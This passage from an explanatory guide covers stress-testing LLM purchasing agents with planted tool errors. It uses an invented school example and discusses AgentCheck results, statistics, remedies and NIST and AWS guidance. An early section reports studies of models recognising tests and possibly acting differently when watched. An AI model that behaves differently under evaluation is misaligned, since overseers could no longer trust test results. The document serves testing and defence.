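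*SSCBench* also uses a language model to play the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that agents' success rates in the same simulated shop varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Using different customer models could easily explain a difference of a few points between two studies. It is much less likely to explain the rise from 66% to 100% when the researchers removed the cue to check, because all the *SSCBench* runs used the same simulated customer.

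### Do the models know it is a test?

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether recorded conversations came from tests or from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. The paper treats this as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, and it did not measure whether models change their behaviour when they suspect a test.

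Models seldom say during a task that they suspect it is a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) planted hints in the user's message or a tool return. In their written reasoning, the models treated the task as a test in 2.7% of runs with hints from the user and 0.9% of runs with hints from a tool. A model can suspect a test without writing it down, so the true rates of suspicion are probably higher.

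Careless details can reveal to an agent that it is being tested. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) found that agents in early trials noticed equipment readings of zero, clocks that started at zero and placeholder names. After the researchers fixed these details, the agents stopped describing their surroundings as a simulation in their reports.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because of how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test.

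If an agent suspects a test, the measured rate at which it adopts planted errors could be too low or too high. It is too low if a strange tool result makes the agent suspicious and it checks more carefully than usual. Findings of high adoption would still hold in that case, but findings of good resistance would be in doubt. The rate is too high if the agent decides that no real customer is involved and doesn't bother to check. None of these studies measured how suspicion changes an agent's trust in a false tool result. Paired runs help if the agent is equally suspicious in both, but not if the planted error causes the suspicion.

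## How to build a stress test for these dependencies

Suppose the school wants to know how its purchasing system copes with wrong inputs before using it for real orders. As before, a buyer agent researches prices with a search tool and works out the cost with a calculator, and an approver agent decides on the order. The school has since given the approver its own search tool and a copy of the original request, so it has a better chance of catching the buyer's mistakes. All the figures for this system are invented.

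### Listing the dependencies and stating a claim

The tester first runs some ordinary orders and lists all the outside information that enters either agent's input. A list based only on the agents' tools would miss the purchasing policy, which the software adds automatically. The school's system depends on the shops' price pages, the calculator's results, the policy and the buyer's message. Both agents read the policy and may find the same price page, so an error in either source could mislead both.

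The tester then states a claim specific enough for a result to contradict, such as "If one shop lists the new edition at the old edition's price, and the publisher's page has the right price, the system makes the wrong decision on fewer than 5% of orders." The tester should write this down before the first run, so that nobody can change the threshold afterwards.

Some checks don't need a language model. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, replace the model with prepared replies and check what the software around it does. The school could feed in a reply that approves a $2,604 order and see whether the software blocks the order. These tests are cheap to run and give the same result every time, but they can't measure adoption because no model is reading the inputs.

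### Choosing the errors

The tester plants one silent error and one open failure in each dependency. The examples below use the order for 40 textbooks at $62 each, with a correct total of $2,604 and an approval limit of $2,000.

| Dependency | Silent error | Expected behaviour | Open failure | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price page | New edition listed at $45 | Find $62 on the publisher's page and use it | Search times out | Try again, then try another source or report that the price is missing |
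| Calculator | Returns $1,904 | Redo the sum and report $2,604 | Returns an error code | Do the sum another way |
| Policy | Old version with a $3,000 limit | Find the newer version and refer the order to the head | No policy arrives | Ask for it, without guessing the limit |
| Buyer's message | 30 copies for $1,953 | Compare it with the request for 40 | Message never arrives | Ask the buyer to send it again |

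Every silent error in the table makes the approver more likely to approve an order that should go to the head. If the test contained only errors like these, an approver that referred every order to the head would look perfect. Some errors should therefore make the approver more likely to refer an order it could approve itself. For example, 25 copies at $62 come to $1,627.50 with delivery, which the approver can approve, but a false price of $82 raises the total to $2,152.50, which would have to go to the head.

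Each silent error also needs counterevidence that meets He and colleagues' conditions and that the agents can reach. To check this, the tester can tell the system that a price is suspect and ask for the right one. If the system still can't find the correct price of $62, the tester can move that book to a separate group, where the best response is to report the price as unconfirmed.

The behaviour a test expects from the agent has to fit the evidence. In *AgentCheck*, an open-source tool from July 2026 for testing agents, an agent that receives contradictory results passes only if it acknowledges the conflict and doesn't pick a side. That rule would be wrong for the textbook example, because the publisher is the better authority on its own book.

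### Recording a run and replaying it

If the shop changed its real price between the clean run and the faulted run, the tester could mistake the effect of that change for the effect of the planted error. AgentCheck avoids this by saving the tools' replies:

1. In the clean run, the agent uses its real tools. AgentCheck saves each reply with the tool's name, the input and the position of the call.
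2. In the faulted run, the agent starts the same task again and receives the saved replies, except that AgentCheck changes one of them.
3. If the developer adds a remedy, AgentCheck runs the task a third time with the same fault.

In the faulted run, the agent may make a call it didn't make in the clean run, such as a search for the publisher's page. AgentCheck has no saved reply for that call, so it sends it to the real tool. The school's tester could save the publisher's pages in advance to keep these replies constant too. The clean run also carries out real actions, so the tester needs a dummy ordering system to avoid buying 40 textbooks.

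AgentCheck comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. The table groups the faults into three categories and shows how many scenarios each agent passed.

| Model | Tool failures (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Attacks (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

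Every model did worst on bad data, which included outdated, contradictory and off-topic results, and empty results with no error message. In one scenario, the user wanted India's most recent population figure, and AgentCheck replaced the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The altered reply still showed the year, but Gemini and Llama presented the census figure as current. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini gave the 2024 figure.

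With only ten scenarios per fault, these scores are rough. Llama passed eight of ten server-error scenarios in the main test, but only five when AgentCheck's developers reran the suite as a baseline for testing remedies. The developers also repeated 36 scenarios, got identical results and concluded that differences between runs come from the fault rather than from noise, but Llama's drop is a reason to doubt that conclusion.

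### Repeating the clean runs

Agents often do the same task differently even when nothing is wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* measured this with six models on 24 tasks in simulated systems, such as travel booking and share trading. It compared the final state of each system (the bookings, files or trades the agent left behind) with the state after a separate clean run by the same model.

| Condition | Same final state as a separate clean run |
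|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 60.4% |
| Timeout | 59.6% |
| Renamed input | 59.2% |
| Tool removed | 39.9% |

The final state differed between two clean runs in 36.7% of cases, and between a clean run and a run with a timeout in about 40%, so the timeout had no clear effect. Only removing a tool clearly changed the final state. The tester should therefore run each clean order several times, say three, and each faulted order just as often.

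This measure can also miss damage, because a wrong value that an agent only reads may change what it tells the user without changing any booking or file. The school should check what the agents write as well as what they order.

### Planting errors singly, in a shared source and together

The tester starts with one error at a time, because when several are combined it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. Next, the tester puts the false price in the buyer's search results only, then in both agents' results. Yu and colleagues' experiments suggest that an error both agents can see will do much more damage than one only a single agent can see.

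The tester should leave combinations of errors for last. The four silent errors alone make six pairs, so the tester should start with pairs that are likely to occur together or that disable a check. One good choice is an outdated shop page on a day when the publisher's website is down, because the system then has to report that it can't confirm the price. The tester needs to score each error separately, because a price that is too low and a calculator that gives too high a result can produce the right total by accident.

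### Confirming that the error arrived

For every run, the tester should record whether the false text entered an agent's input. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that does this by marking the affected step in the run's record.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, 55 of the 450 runs that should have contained faults (12.2%) had none. In at least 17 of them, the agent answered without calling a tool. Excluding these 55 runs raised the average drop in task scores from 60% to 67%. Both figures are useful, since the lower one measures the effect of faulty tools across the whole set of tasks, including runs where the agent never met a fault.

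Leaving runs out can also distort a comparison. If the buyer misses the false page mainly on easy books, the remaining faulted runs will involve harder books than average. The tester should therefore leave out the matching clean runs too.

### Scoring more than the final answer

For each run, the tester answers six questions:

| Score | Question |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Did an agent use the false value as true? |
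| Override | Did it do so on a book whose price the model knew without searching? |
| Checking | Did it look at evidence that could expose the error before using the value? |
| Warning | Did it tell the next reader that the value was doubtful? |
| Recovery | Was the final result correct? |
| Harm before recovery | What had already happened by then? |

Suppose the buyer uses the $45 price without checking it, and the approver approves the order. An hour later, the approver looks up the publisher's price, cancels the order and refers a corrected one to the head. The run counts as both an adoption and a recovery. If the shop charges $25 for the cancellation, the harm before recovery is $25.

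A stress test needs clean runs, where the tool works correctly, to measure how often agents raise false alarms. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of clean runs, so the 58.8% figure alone overstates how well they detected wrong values.

Separate scores can also reveal differences that cancel out. Reasoning models in the same study noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered at about the same rate.

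### How many runs are enough

Suppose the tester plants a wrong calculator result in 100 orders, each for a different book, and the system adopts it in 12. The estimated adoption rate is 12%, but another 100 orders might give 9% or 16%. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates and works well even when failures are rare. With n runs and an observed rate p, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

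For 12 out of 100, the interval is about 7% to 20%, so this result can't support a claim that the adoption rate is below 5%.

A test with no failures still leaves some risk. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs would be

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

So 300 faultless runs only rule out rates above roughly 1%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Ten runs on each of ten books give less information than 100 independent runs if the buyer tends to fail repeatedly on the same books. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs on the same book, they are equivalent to 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18, independent runs. A 12% adoption rate would then have an interval of about 4% to 34%.

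The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on statistics in February 2026. Its summary of that guidance, *New Report*, makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on the questions in a test and its accuracy on similar questions in general. More runs on the same ten books would show how well the buyer handles those ten, but the school needs more books to learn how it handles textbooks in general.

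To measure the effect of an error, the tester can compare the clean and faulted runs for the same book. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs of runs, the system is right only in the clean run for 14 pairs and only in the faulted run for 3. The other 83 pairs have the same outcome in both runs, so they don't show whether the error helps or hurts. McNemar's test uses the remaining 17. If the error had no effect, they would tend to split evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3 would happen about 1.3% of the time.

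Testing all eight faults on 100 books, with three clean runs and three runs per fault, takes 2,700 runs. A tester with a smaller budget can first cut runs for open failures, where a problem common enough to matter will usually show up quickly.

### Turning a test result into operating risk

Suppose the system adopts the false textbook price in 40 of 100 runs where it sees it. That doesn't mean 40% of the school's orders will be wrong, because most price pages are correct. If 2% of pages are wrong and the system adopts 40% of the wrong prices, each look-up leads to an adopted error with a probability of 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.8%. For an order of ten different books, with independent errors, the chance of at least one adopted error is

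1 − (1 − 0.008)^10 ≈ 8%

The test measured only the 40%, and that figure applies only to errors like the planted ones. The test can't show how often real pages are wrong, how many look-ups a typical order needs or whether errors tend to occur together. The school has to get that information from its own records. For instance, it could check 300 price pages from past orders by hand. If six were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 4.3%.

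The table shows how the risk for a ten-book order depends on the two rates. The adoption rates of 31% and 50% are the ends of the 95% interval for 40 out of 100.

| Share of pages that are wrong | 31% adopted | 40% adopted | 50% adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% | 18% | 22% |

A school that knew little about its price pages would learn more from checking them than from running more planted-error tests.

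The results also depend on whether errors occur independently. If one database supplies all ten prices and they are all wrong on 2% of orders, the chance of at least one adopted error falls to about 2%, but an affected order contains about four adopted errors on average.

The result is still only the probability of an error, and errors differ in how much harm they do. A price that is wrong by $1 may do none, but a false limit in the policy could affect every large order until someone notices.

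### Testing a remedy

Suppose the school considers telling the approver to check every price on the publisher's page. The tester should use the same books and faults to compare this version with the current system and with a version that just gets a second attempt and the same number of searches, like Tao and Yin's control. The tester also has to run all three versions with correct inputs.

| Version | Wrong decisions, false price (of 100) | Wrong decisions, correct inputs (of 100) | Searches per order |
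|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 40 | 2 | 3 |
| Plain second attempt | 36 | 2 | 6 |
| Check the publisher's page | 12 | 5 | 6 |

The check prevents most of the failures caused by a false price, and the second attempt shows that extra searching explains little of the gain. But the check also seems to cause a few new mistakes, perhaps because the approver sometimes opens the page for the wrong edition. Suppose each order is for one book and 2% of the price pages are wrong. In 1,000 orders, the current system would make about 28 wrong decisions:

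20 × 0.40 + 980 × 0.02 ≈ 28

With the check, it would make about 51:

20 × 0.12 + 980 × 0.05 ≈ 51

On these figures, the remedy reduces wrong decisions overall only if more than about 10% of pages are wrong. Below that rate, it could still be worthwhile if the mistakes it adds are harmless referrals to the head and the ones it prevents cost money.

The rise from 2 to 5 mistakes could easily be chance, so the tester shouldn't reject the remedy yet. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 2% to 5%, the tester needs nearly 600 clean runs of each version. Even a small rise in mistakes on clean runs matters a lot when most inputs are correct, so a remedy test may need more clean runs than faulted ones.

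AgentCheck's own tests of remedies on Llama show why these controls matter:

| Scenarios passed (of 10) | No remedy | Retry failed calls | Filter out injected instructions | All three remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Permission refused | 3 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Outdated data | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

(The third remedy helps the agent handle changes in the format of a tool's output.)

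AgentCheck changes only one reply, so a second call can reach a working tool, and retrying therefore seems to work perfectly on visible failures. A real permission refusal would usually still be there on the second call. Retrying can't fix outdated data, because the call appears to have succeeded and the agent has no reason to repeat it. There is no obvious reason why the filter would help with server errors, so the rise from five to ten may be chance.

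AgentCheck confirms a fix when the checks that failed on one fault now pass. Its standard procedure doesn't run the fix on the clean task, so a developer has to check separately whether the fix causes new harm. AgentCheck's developers also warn that a confirmed fix doesn't certify that an agent is robust in general.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tested an obvious remedy, instructing the agent to check after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. The instruction did not help two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, which noticed 60.6% of plausible wrong values without it and 59.6% with it.

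### What published guidance asks for

Official guidance on testing AI doesn't yet describe a test like this one. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft that covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, published guidance that excludes agent evaluations and refers readers to NIST's draft and other documents for the extra problems that agents raise. In August, NIST (2026) announced a broader testing framework that includes agents.

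Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that NIST's draft focuses too much on average accuracy. It asks NIST to recommend repeated runs (the researchers use five per task in their own work), deliberate faults and reports of how serious each failure is. These proposals would improve most agent tests, but the suggested faults are tool errors, timeouts and changes in data format, so they don't cover a correctly formatted page with the wrong price.

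Singapore's framework for agents asks organisations to test tool use and robustness to errors repeatedly and in realistic conditions, according to a summary by LatticeFlow, an AI testing company.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives more practical instructions in *Appendix A*, which lists 150 recommended practices for agents. One of them, *Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, calls for a set of failure tests for every agent and a new test after each real incident. Its examples include unavailable tools, timeouts, empty results, lost messages and corrupted handoffs. Another, *Regularly test degraded system performance*, recommends deliberately introducing faults at least monthly and deciding in advance what counts as acceptable behaviour.

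Neither practice includes a working tool that returns a plausible wrong value, and neither specifies the number of runs or requires clean controls. AWS lists separate practices for validating tool outputs and for monitoring the spread of invented information. AWS's *Design multi-layered testing frameworks* also recommends shadow tests, in which a new version of an agent works on real requests alongside the current one, but users never see its answers. The school could use records from this kind of test to estimate how often its price pages are wrong.

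AWS also recommends blocking a new version of an agent when tests fail. That rule suits ordinary software, which usually gives the same result each time, but an agent with a 99% chance of passing each of 100 independent tests will fail at least one 63% of the time. The school would do better to set a maximum failure rate for each kind of fault, and to block a new version immediately only for failures it can never accept, such as placing an order over the limit without the head's approval.
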